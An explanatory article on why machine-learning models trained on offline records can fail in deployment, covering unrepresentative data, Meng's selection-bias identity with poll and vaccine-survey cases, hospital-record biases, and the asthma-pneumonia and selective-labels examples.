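# Gaps between offline training and real deployment: unrepresentative data and objectives that are hard to write down

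## The learning problem and the task it stands for

Machine learning produces computer programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. A developer gathers past records, chooses a numerical score that separates good answers from bad ones, and runs an algorithm that searches for the program with the best score on those records. People then use the resulting program, called the trained model, in a different setting, such as a hospital ward, a bank or a mail server. Gaps can arise between training and use because the records may misrepresent the cases the model handles, and the score may capture only part of what people want from it.

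### Supervised learning

In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) credit supervised learning, one form of machine learning, with most of the field's successes in industry. Supervised learning uses a set of records called examples. Each example pairs features, the facts available when someone needs a prediction, with a label, the right answer. For a house, the features might be its floor area, number of bedrooms and walking distance to the town centre, and the label its sale price. For an email, the features are the text and the sender, and the label is "spam" or "genuine". Sometimes the label is already on file, such as whether a patient died within the year, and sometimes the developer pays people to supply it.

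A model f takes the features x of a case and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ compares the prediction with the label y and returns a number, by convention lower for better predictions. For quantities such as prices, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. For categories, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The error rate is hard to minimise directly because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. Developers therefore train on a smoother surrogate, most often cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability, so even in the textbook case training minimises a substitute for the error rate that developers report.

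Training means choosing the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to make the average loss over the n training records as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) · ( ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

The standard method is gradient descent. The algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

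A low average on the training records proves little by itself. A flexible enough model can memorise every record and still be useless on a new one, a failure known as overfitting. So before training begins the developer sets some records aside at random, the test set, and afterwards computes the average loss on those. What the developer would like to know is the expected loss over the whole process that produced the records. Write P for the training distribution, the probabilities with which cases occur in that process. The quantity of interest is then the generalisation error:

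formal loss under P = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from P

Nobody can compute this exactly because P is unknown, but the test set gives an estimate whose precision depends on its size. Zhang and colleagues calculate how large it must be. For an error rate, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most √(0.25/n), so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many records. About 2,500 test records bring one standard deviation down to 0.01, and 10,000 bring two standard deviations within that margin. A stricter bound, valid for any finite sample and not just in the limit, requires roughly 15,000.

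Offline training and testing rest on the assumption that the training cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, which statisticians abbreviate to IID. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, a study of image classifiers, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wrote that the step from a low test error to good performance on future cases "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning". Splitting the records at random ensures that the training and test sets come from the same distribution, but it doesn't ensure that next year's cases will.

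### Offline data, and learning by acting

In supervised learning the developer collects the data first and the algorithm learns from it later, with no further contact with the world. Zhang and colleagues give this the name offline learning. The word has nothing to do with the internet. A language model that learns to predict words in a stored collection of text is learning offline in exactly this sense, even if every page of the collection came from the web. (That kind of training is called self-supervised, because the text itself supplies the labels.)

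In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learning system acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that is in some state s, chooses an action a, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning consists of finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. No one supplies the correct action for each state. In chess, the only reward may come at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the algorithm has to work out which of forty moves was responsible for the result.

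Reinforcement learning also has a quantity called the value function, and the name invites confusion. It is the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. A value function in this narrow sense is a forecast of future reward, and it can be perfectly accurate even when the reward measures the wrong thing. In the broad sense, common in philosophy and economics, a value function is any function that assigns each outcome a single number for how good it is. Its nearest counterpart in reinforcement learning is the reward. People who ask whether human aims fit into a single function are using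 the broad sense.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning a new policy for acting from a fixed dataset that another policy collected, without any further interaction. This is useful when trial and error would be expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible, the reasons listed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, the new policy may lead to states about which the dataset contains no information.

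### Two divergences

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) described both gaps, though its main topic was what people mean when they ask for a model they can interpret. The common measures of a model's quality require only its predictions and the true labels. If someone who already has a good score on such a measure still asks for an explanation, they want something the score does not capture. Lipton concluded that the demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between the formal objective of supervised learning, which he identified with predictive performance on a test set, and the real consequences of deploying the model. Whether explanations can make up for this mismatch is a separate question.

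The mismatch can arise because the offline training data is "not perfectly representative of the likely deployment environment". Lipton's everyday example is product recommendation, where new products keep arriving and tastes change from day to day, so a model trained on last season's purchases is out of date. In his more extreme examples, using the model changes the environment, as when a hospital responds to a low predicted risk by withdrawing the treatment that had kept the risk low.

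The other gap is that real aims are often "difficult to encode as simple real-valued functions", which return one number. In one of Lipton's examples, a medical researcher who studies long-term patient records may want to find causes, as with smoking and cancer. That aim is clear, but the loss function measures only predictive accuracy, and a model can predict accurately from correlations that aren't causal. In his hiring example, an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality together, and it is much less clear what number would represent all three.

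Lipton did not strictly separate the two divergences. Just after the hiring example, he added that the same problem can arise when the dynamics of the deployment environment differ from those of training. He argued from examples rather than measurements, which is enough to establish that the gaps exist but not how large they are. He thought richer loss functions would help with some problems. Reinforcement learning can address part of the difficulty because it models the interaction between a system and its surroundings, but it requires letting the system experiment on the world. It also needs a well-defined scalar objective, so he thought a change of method was unlikely to help with an aim like fairness, where people struggle to say precisely what success would be. The basic formulation still relies on such an objective. In the December 2025 revision of Murphy's overview, the agent maximises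 an expected sum of single numbers.

### Splitting the difference

An invented example with simple arithmetic shows how the gaps differ. A company trains a spam filter on archived mail and then installs it for its staff. Q denotes the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which cases occur in actual use. The formal loss is the error rate, which weights all errors equally. But the staff say that losing a genuine message is as bad as having to delete four pieces of spam, so the real loss counts 1 for each piece of spam that gets through and 4 for each genuine message that disappears.

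| Quantity | Cases | Yardstick | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 1,000 archived messages in the test set | error rate | 0.08 |
| Formal loss under P | all mail of the kind in the archive | error rate | 0.09 |
| Formal loss under Q | mail that arrives in use | error rate | 0.15 |
| Real cost under Q | mail that arrives in use | weighted cost | 0.24 |

The last two rows fit together as follows. Out of every 100 messages in use the filter gets 15 wrong. Twelve are spam let through, at a cost of 12, and three are genuine messages lost, at a cost of 12 more, which makes 24 per 100 messages. The distance between what the developer measured and what the staff suffer then splits into three parts:

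real cost under Q − measured loss
= (real cost under Q − formal loss under Q)
+ (formal loss under Q − formal loss under P)
+ (formal loss under P − measured loss)

The real cost of 0.24 exceeds the measured loss of 0.08 by 0.16, which is the sum of an objective gap of 0.09, a distribution gap of 0.06 and a sampling gap of 0.01. The three gaps add up to the full difference for any model and any numbers, because the intermediate quantities cancel. Any of the gaps can be negative, so the measured loss may match the real cost even when two of the gaps are large, if they have opposite signs.

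Recht and colleagues used a similar decomposition to find out why image classifiers lost accuracy on newly collected photographs. Their decomposition has a distribution gap but no objective gap, because they scored the classifiers the same way on both test sets. It also separates ordinary sampling error from what they call the adaptivity gap, which is how much repeatedly tuning models on one test set inflates their scores on it. In the spam example, both effects would be part of the 0.01.

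A held-out test set drawn from P bears only on the sampling gap. The developer of the spam filter sees 0.08 and can work out that, with 1,000 test messages and a true error rate near 0.09, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.009. That is a correct statement about archived mail. It contains no hint of the 0.15 or the 0.24. With 100,000 test messages the typical error falls to about 0.0009, the measured loss settles close to 0.09, and a difference of 0.15 from the real cost remains. More data from P shrinks the sampling gap and nothing else. (The developer might also retrain on the extra messages, and the new filter might do better everywhere. But the training pushes only towards low loss on archived mail, so any narrowing of the other two gaps is a by-product.)

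To see the distribution gap, the developer needs labelled cases from Q, which are hard to get in advance. For this reason, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes testing, where labels are available, from deployment, where they are typically missing at the moment of prediction. *Tutorial* (2019), an introduction to safe and reliable machine learning, notes that the deployment environment may not yet exist during training and that modellers typically assume their data are representative.

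How the total gap is split between the objective and the new mail depends on the order in which they are measured. Suppose that on archived mail the filter's nine errors per 100 messages consist of eight pieces of spam let through and one genuine message lost, for a real cost of 0.12. Someone who compared cost with error rate on the archive would find an objective gap of only 0.03 and attribute the other 0.12 to the new mail. The total is 0.15 either way, but the split changes because the new mail tripled the number of lost messages. That harm belongs to both gaps, since the change in the mail led to more of the errors that the formal loss undercounts. The same loss function can therefore look nearly adequate on old records and be a poor one in use.

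The sum also requires the cost and the loss to be in the same units. In the example, the staff supplied the exchange rate by treating one lost message as equal to four pieces of spam. If they had disagreed about the rate, or if the lost message had been a court summons, the table might have no figure of 0.24. Extreme stakes also cause problems. Zhang and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives a wild mushroom a 20 per cent chance of being a deadly death cap. The most probable label is "safe", but the risk is still too high to eat it, which they show by setting the cost of eating a death cap at infinity. This works well for a single decision. In an average over many decisions, however, any system with the slightest chance of that error has an infinite expected cost, so the average can't distinguish a careful system from a reckless one. The distribution gap and the sampling gap avoid these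 difficulties because each compares the formal loss with itself. The objective gap can be measured only where somebody can assign a numerical cost to the outcomes, and often nobody can do this for the aims that are hardest to write down.

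## What makes a sample representative

Lipton called offline training data imperfectly representative. Statisticians have argued about the word "representative" since the 1890s. Roughly, a sample is representative if it supports correct conclusions about a stated population for a stated purpose. This definition doesn't specify what the sample has to look like, and people have given conflicting answers.

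In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what writers mean by "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses Kruskal and Mosteller found. Some writers mean a miniature of the population, with every group present in its true proportion. Others mean coverage, with every relevant group present in some number. A third use is a set of typical cases, and a fourth is a sample that no selective force has shaped, which in practice usually requires random sampling. Some writers call a sample representative without any justification, and others use the term as a placeholder for a sampling method they go on to describe.

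One sample can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 live in the city, 900 on farms and 100 in a mining village. Lung disease affects 10 per cent of the city patients, 20 per cent of the farm patients and 40 per cent of the villagers, or 11.2 per cent of all patients. A researcher who can examine 100 people might take 90 from the city, 9 from farms and 1 from the village. Her sample is then a miniature of the patient population by residence. But if she fills her quotas from the waiting room, the people she examines will be sicker than the other patients, and she can learn almost nothing about the village from one villager. If she takes 34, 33 and 33 instead, she covers every group, but the proportions are wrong and the raw rate of disease in her sample will be about 23 per cent, about twice the true figure. A hundred city patients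 of average age would be typical but would include no farmers or villagers. If she draws 100 names at random, no selective force is at work, but there is a 36 per cent chance that she draws no villager.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes a case in which a sample was accepted as typical despite poor coverage. The public took *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a portrait of the ordinary American community. The Lynds had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they also wanted one with few black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They then left Muncie's growing black population out of their results.

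The hospital researcher can correct the estimate from her 34–33–33 sample if she drew people at random within each group. She knows that she took 33 of the 100 villagers but only 34 of the 9,000 city patients, so she can weight each person by the number of patients he or she stands for, and the weighted estimate will on average be 11.2 per cent. Chasalow and Levy point out that the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in a 1934 paper, applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. In that sense, a lopsided sample qualifies if everyone in the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Matching a sample to the population on residence and age doesn't ensure that it also matches on diet or income. Random selection favours no characteristic, measured or not, though this holds only on average over many draws.

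Many offline data sets consist of the patients who turned up, the customers who clicked, or the users who agreed to answer questions, rather than a random sample. An exact formula gives the error this causes in an average.

### How much a little selection costs

An agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng which to trust more, a survey of 5 per cent of a population or administrative records on 80 per cent of it. Meng answered in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) with an identity that takes a few lines to derive.

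Suppose that the population has N members and that member j has the value Yⱼ, for example 1 for someone who plans to vote for a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else. Let Rⱼ be 1 if the data set contains member j and 0 if it doesn't. The data set has n records, and f = n/N is the fraction of the population in it. Write "avg" for an average over all N members, whether or not they are in the data set. The sample mean is the total of the recorded values divided by the number of records, which equals avg(RY)/avg(R). Subtracting the population mean gives

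sample mean − population mean
= avg(RY)/avg(R) − avg(Y)
= [avg(RY) − avg(R)·avg(Y)] / avg(R)

The numerator is the covariance of R and Y, and the denominator is f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R, which is 1 for a fraction f of the population and 0 for the rest, is √(f(1−f)). With ρ for the correlation between R and Y, and σ for the standard deviation of Y, the result is

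sample mean − population mean = ρ · √((1−f)/f) · σ = ρ · √((N−n)/n) · σ

To check this by hand, suppose that in a population of ten people, five have the value 1 and five have the value 0, and that a sample of four includes three people with the value 1. The sample mean is 0.75 and the population mean is 0.5, a difference of 0.25. The correlation ρ is 0.408, √(6/4) is 1.225 and σ is 0.5, and their product is also 0.25.

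Because the identity is pure algebra, it holds for any data set, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the data set and negative if they are less likely to be. Nobody can calculate it from the data set alone, because everyone in the data set has R = 1.

In a simple random sample, where every possible set of n members is equally likely, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N. For the 231,557,000 people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016, that is about 0.00007. When people choose whether to be in the sample, ρ is not guaranteed to be that small.

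Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample with the same expected squared error. For a random sample of m people from a large population, that error is σ²/m. Setting it equal to the square of the identity's right-hand side and solving for m gives

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1−f)·ρ²)

Meng applied this to the polls before the 2016 presidential election. He guessed that together they might have reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people. He estimated from a large election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for the intention to vote for Donald Trump. With f = 0.01 and ρ² = 0.000025, the effective sample size is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400.

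If 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters in an evenly divided electorate answer polls and 1.05 per cent of everyone else does, the correlation between supporting him and answering is only 0.005 in magnitude, but the combined polls put him at 47.5 per cent instead of 50. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million random responses is under 0.07 percentage points, so anyone who relied on it would be almost certain of an estimate that is 2.5 points too low.

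The formula depends on the fraction of the population recorded, f, rather than the number of records, n, so an enormous data set can still give a poor estimate. If ρ is 0.05, records on half of the electorate, about 115 million people, have an effective sample size of 400. Nearly complete records can give very good estimates, however. Meng compared administrative data on 80 per cent of a population with a survey of 1 per cent that had a 60 per cent response rate. The administrative data give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the factor drops to 13.

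### Three surveys and an official count

Researchers rarely learn ρ, because calculating it requires already knowing the population mean. The American vaccination campaign of 2021 was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a running count of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three online surveys of adults with that count.

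| Survey | Recruitment | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | random sample of active Facebook users, invited in their news feeds | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | random sample of households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number (about 81 per cent of those on file) | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
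| Axios-Ipsos | standing panel, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook-recruited survey had an effective sample size below 10. A random sample of ten people would typically miss a rate near 50 per cent by about 16 points. The survey's 95 per cent confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and centred on the wrong values. The much wider intervals of the Axios-Ipsos survey contained the CDC figure in 10 waves out of 11. The CDC's count also has errors, but even a 10 per cent error, about 6 points in mid-May, would not explain gaps of 14 and 17 points.

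Part of the explanation is who answered. People with no education beyond high school make up 39 per cent of American adults, but they were only 21 per cent of the Facebook-recruited sample, even after weighting. The Household Pulse did weight for education and race, so it matched the country in those respects, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Small surveys can be biased too. Of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at, two also missed the CDC figure.

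The Carnegie Mellon University group that designed the Facebook-recruited survey objected to an earlier draft of the study, which had put the survey's effective sample size at 20. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but argued that it was never meant to estimate national levels. They had built it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in individual cities and counties. For that they needed tens of thousands of responses a day, and a bias that stayed the same or changed slowly would do little harm.

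Reinhart and Tibshirani also questioned what the calculated ρ measures. Bradley and colleagues had put each survey's total error into Meng's identity, so their ρ includes the effect of false answers as well as selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have been vaccinated. The calculated ρ would be large even though selection caused none of the error. Question wording may have mattered in the real surveys too. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have" as one of the answers, which may have made it easier for people to admit they were unvaccinated. Nobody had compared the different wordings on the same population. The objection weakens the case that selection caused the 17-point error, but it doesn't change the size of the error.

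Another of Bradley and colleagues' findings conflicts with the argument from trends. The errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in mid-May, so both big surveys exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign. Reinhart and Tibshirani replied with a model in which the error grows even though the selection mechanism stays the same. In the model, one half of the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to respond. That half supplies 80 per cent of the responses, so the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. As the true rate rises from 15 to 60 per cent, the estimate rises from 18 to 72 per cent, and the error grows from 3 points to 12.

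The model explains how the error could grow, and it shows that ρ can rise without data collection getting worse. But the survey's trend is too steep, since the true rate rises by 45 points in the model and the survey shows a rise of 54. The survey could still get the direction and timing of changes right, and it could rank places. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, close to the survey's worst date, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

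*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument from trends on American data from February to May 2021. The Facebook-recruited survey had a median effective sample size of 15 for the level of vaccination and 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. The median error in the weekly change was only 0.7 points, but the true rate was rising by just 3 to 4 points a week, so the survey overstated a typical week's rise by about a fifth, much as in the model. Over a whole season such errors add up, so the designers' argument holds for week-to-week monitoring but fails for the total rise over several months.

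The Indian edition of the survey did worse. Yang and colleagues found that, with about 25,000 responses a week, it overestimated adult vaccination by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a telephone survey with about 2,700. The median effective sample sizes were 2 and 9, respectively. (One author works for the organisation that ran the telephone survey.) After weighting, the telephone survey closely matched the census on age, sex, education and rural residence, so its 14-point error probably comes from other differences between people who answered and people who didn't.

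### From an average to a predictor

Everything so far is about estimating averages and changes in them. Meng left the harder problem of predicting for individuals to a later paper, and the lesson for a trained model is different.

The simplest predictor ignores the features and returns the same number for every case. Its average squared error on the training records is lowest when that number is the mean of their labels. Trained without weights on the hospital's 34–33–33 sample, it would give every patient a 23 per cent risk of lung disease, and Meng's identity would describe its error exactly. A model that uses each patient's place of residence can learn risks of roughly 10, 20 and 40 per cent from the same records, give or take several points because there are so few people. Those risks are about right for each kind of patient, although the sample's proportions are still wrong. The 34–33–33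 sample is better for training this model than the 90–9–1 miniature, which has only one villager and might lead the model to put the village's risk at either 0 or 100 per cent.

People who build data sets for machine learning seem to reason this way. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced data sets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 61 per cent described their data in terms of coverage and 14 per cent in terms of a miniature (a paper could do both). Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. According to Chasalow and Levy, some hold that a study of causes, unlike an opinion poll, does not need a representative sample, while others defend the scientific value of describing populations accurately.

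Wrong proportions are harmless only if the relation between features and label is the same in the records as in use, a situation statisticians call covariate shift. This condition fails for patients from the waiting room, who are sicker than other people from the same place. It probably failed for the vaccine surveys too. If the Household Pulse's respondents had been like the rest of their educational and racial groups, correcting the proportions should have removed much of its error. A model trained on those responses to predict who had been vaccinated would probably have overestimated the vaccination rate for many kinds of people, however many of each kind had answered.

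The records must also contain enough cases of every kind of patient, which gets harder as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds. The model must also be flexible enough to handle each kind differently. Otherwise its fit is a compromise between them, and the proportions in the training data determine which patients it fits best. So adding varied data doesn't always help. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a 2011 finding by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros that an image classifier became less effective when given additional training data whose biases did not match those of the test data.

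Proportions matter again in testing, even when these conditions hold, because an error rate is an average over cases. If the test records come from the population the model will serve, Meng's identity applies to them with each case's loss in place of Y. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong about 5 per cent of city patients, 10 per cent of farm patients and 30 per cent of villagers. Its error rate over all 10,000 patients is 5.7 per cent, but an unweighted test on a 34–33–33 sample would give about 15 per cent. A 90–9–1 test sample would give a figure near 6 per cent on average, but with only one villager in it, the hospital could not discover the 30 per cent error rate among villagers.

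## What records made for other purposes leave out or distort

Unlike a researcher who chooses her own patients, developers of machine-learning systems mostly work with records that somebody else made for another purpose. Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill insurers, banks to collect debts, and police forces to bring prosecutions. The process that determines which cases, measurements and outcomes are recorded is called the selection mechanism, and it can cause a model to make errors even when every record is correct.

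### Which patients have full records

Researchers who reuse electronic health records often keep only the patients with enough data to analyse. This favours sicker patients, because people acquire medical data mainly by being ill. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) measured this bias in *Hidden in plain sight*. To judge patients' health independently of how full their records were, they used the grade that an anaesthetist gives a patient before a procedure. It runs from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone with a severe disease that constantly threatens life (they left out two rarer grades above 4). For 10,000 patients at three New York hospitals, they counted the days in the previous year with at least one laboratory result.

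After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, grade 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with a laboratory result as grade 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with a medication order. A quarter of the sample had no laboratory results, so a study that required even one would exclude them. Here, the correlation in Meng's identity is between being ill and being in the data set.

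The unadjusted gap was smaller, 9.4 days against 2.9, probably in part because the sample included about 1,800 living organ donors and women in labour, most of them healthy people whom doctors test often. They averaged 6.5 days with results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else. All the patients had needed an anaesthetist, so the ratios may differ among people who rarely go to hospital.

Excluding people with missing test results can change how common an outcome is in a training set. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), an American study, covers 297,861 people, of whom 11.1 per cent later developed a functional impairment. Results for albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1 per cent of the people who developed an impairment and 51.4 per cent of the others. If a developer kept only people with an albumin result, the rate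 of impairment in the data would rise from 11.1 to about 14.9 per cent.

The bias can reverse among the very sickest patients. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) used one hospital's records to repeat a well-known study that had sorted pneumonia patients into five classes of severity. In their 18,715 cases, patients in the supposedly healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of those in the next class. The researchers read the charts and found that some patients had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department. Staff had spent little time recording these patients' symptoms, so they appeared healthy in the records except that they had died. Other patients had never had pneumonia.

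The team then required a coded diagnosis of pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. That left 1,935 cases, and their death rates no longer differed statistically from those in the original study. But very short stays did not require a discharge summary, so the new rule also removed people who died soon after arrival. This may be why deaths in the most severe class now looked slightly too low. Without the original study to compare against, the team would have had trouble telling whether the smaller data set was any better.

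A hospital's records can also miss critical events that happen elsewhere, because a patient may visit several institutions, as Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*.

### Which tests doctors order, and when

A laboratory result exists only because somebody ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how much can be learned from the order without the result. They used records from one year for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, covering 272 kinds of test. For each kind of test a patient had had, they picked one instance at random. They then predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended. All their models used age, sex and race. Some also used the test result, while others instead used the hour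 and weekday of the order and the time since the same test was last done.

Models that used two consecutive tests could be compared for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of these, neither the results nor the timing of the tests improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68 per cent), the timing predicted survival better than the results did.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4 per cent) than patients whose count at 4 pm was abnormally low (93.0 per cent) or abnormally high (91.4 per cent). Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless the patient is very ill, so the hour of the order reflects what the doctor saw and suspected, much of which the record leaves out. Patients with a cholesterol test on file, by contrast, had better odds of survival, because doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered it at routine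 check-ups.

Laboratory values may still be useful despite this result. Agniel and colleagues deliberately chose simple models that each used one kind of test, and they note that some substances in the blood naturally vary over the day.

In the same two hospitals, a model can make good use of these patterns, because a 4 am order will keep predicting danger as long as doctors order tests for the same reasons. But the model has learned the doctors' habits along with the disease. If a hospital starts drawing blood from whole wards at 4 am to have results ready for the morning round, a 4 am test no longer indicates that a doctor was worried about the patient, and the model overestimates the risk for everyone on the ward. Agniel and colleagues warned that a survival model built this way might be useful only where they had built it. Reweighting the patients would not fix the overestimate, because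 the relation between features and label has changed.

Recent studies have measured how much models rely on such patterns. They usually report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths within the next 12 hours among 23,426 intensive-care patients. A model given only how often staff had taken each measurement and where values were missing scored 0.76. One given the clinical values scored 0.85, and one given both scored 0.86. The patterns are informative but add little once a model has the clinical values.

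Measurement frequency also differs by race. After adjustment for severity of illness and other characteristics, staff took white patients' temperature 11.7 times in the first 24 hours and Black patients' 9.7 times. A model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of danger could underestimate the risk to Black patients who are just as ill.

Developers can design a model to depend less on which tests doctors order. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used only tests that belong to standard panels. They filled in every missing value so that the model's input did not show which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. Trained on 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital, the model had an average AUC of 0.734. This fell to 0.57 when the team shuffled which value belonged to which test, which supports their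 conclusion that the model relies on the values. However, the number and spacing of measurements alone, without any test results, gave an AUC of 0.649, a good deal better than chance.

Their model did less well on intensive-care data from Boston. The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease and from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial infections. Lübberstedt and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences in how the two countries code diagnoses, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate these from real differences between the patients.

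For a warning system, it matters whether a prediction comes before or after staff notice the problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites an evaluation of an early alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software. The alarm had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning lowered this to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In an ordinary test on held-out records, an alarm counts as a success even if staff are already preparing antibiotics. The article adds that an updated version of the alarm needs its own evaluation.

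### Outcomes that treatment has changed

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this work. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Another model produced readable if-then rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

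In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it made no medical sense as an effect of asthma. It arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked very well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the asthma patients die in intensive care and that 20 per cent would die at home. Among the other patients, 10 per cent die with ordinary care. The records show death rates of 5 and 10 per cent, and a model trained on them learns that asthma halves the risk. A test on held-out records will confirm this, since the asthma patients in the test set went to intensive care too. But triage requires a different quantity:

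what the model learns: P(death | asthma, the care that hospitals gave)
what triage needs: P(death | asthma, sent home)

A hospital that trusted the model would send asthma patients home because their risk was 5 per cent, but their risk at home would be 20 per cent. Lipton's example of the hospital that withdraws treatment is based on this case.

The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was readable and doctors could see that the rule was wrong. The problem had not shown up in any accuracy score. They decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had learned from the same records and they couldn't check what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model of much the same accuracy to the pneumonia data. In that model, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did a history of chest pain. An expert can delete the asthma term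 from such a model by hand, which removes a known error but doesn't supply the 20 per cent, because hardly anyone with asthma had gone home.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Some decisions leave no outcome to record. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a court finds out whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

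Suppose 1,000 people with the same income and credit score apply for a loan. Their files look identical, but the loan officer talks to them and learns that 600 have steady work and 400 irregular work. If all of them got loans, 5 per cent of the steady workers and 30 per cent of the irregular workers would default. The officer approves 540 of the steady workers and 60 of the irregular ones.

| Decision | Steady work | Irregular work | Would default | Default rate |
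|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 60 | 45 | 7.5% |
| Refused | 60 | 340 | 105 | 26.25% |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 | 150 | 15% |

The bank sees outcomes only for the people it approved. A model trained on its files will predict a 7.5 per cent risk of default for everyone with this income and credit score, although 26 per cent of the refused applicants would default. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to anyone whose predicted risk is below 10 per cent, it will lend to all 1,000 applicants, and twice as many will default as it expects. Testing the model on held-out loans would not reveal the error, because the officer approved those loans as well.

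The error arises because the officer knew something that was not in the file. If he had decided from the file alone, or by tossing a coin, approved and refused applicants with identical files would default at the same rate on average. If he had refused good applicants out of prejudice, the refused group could have been safer than the approved group.

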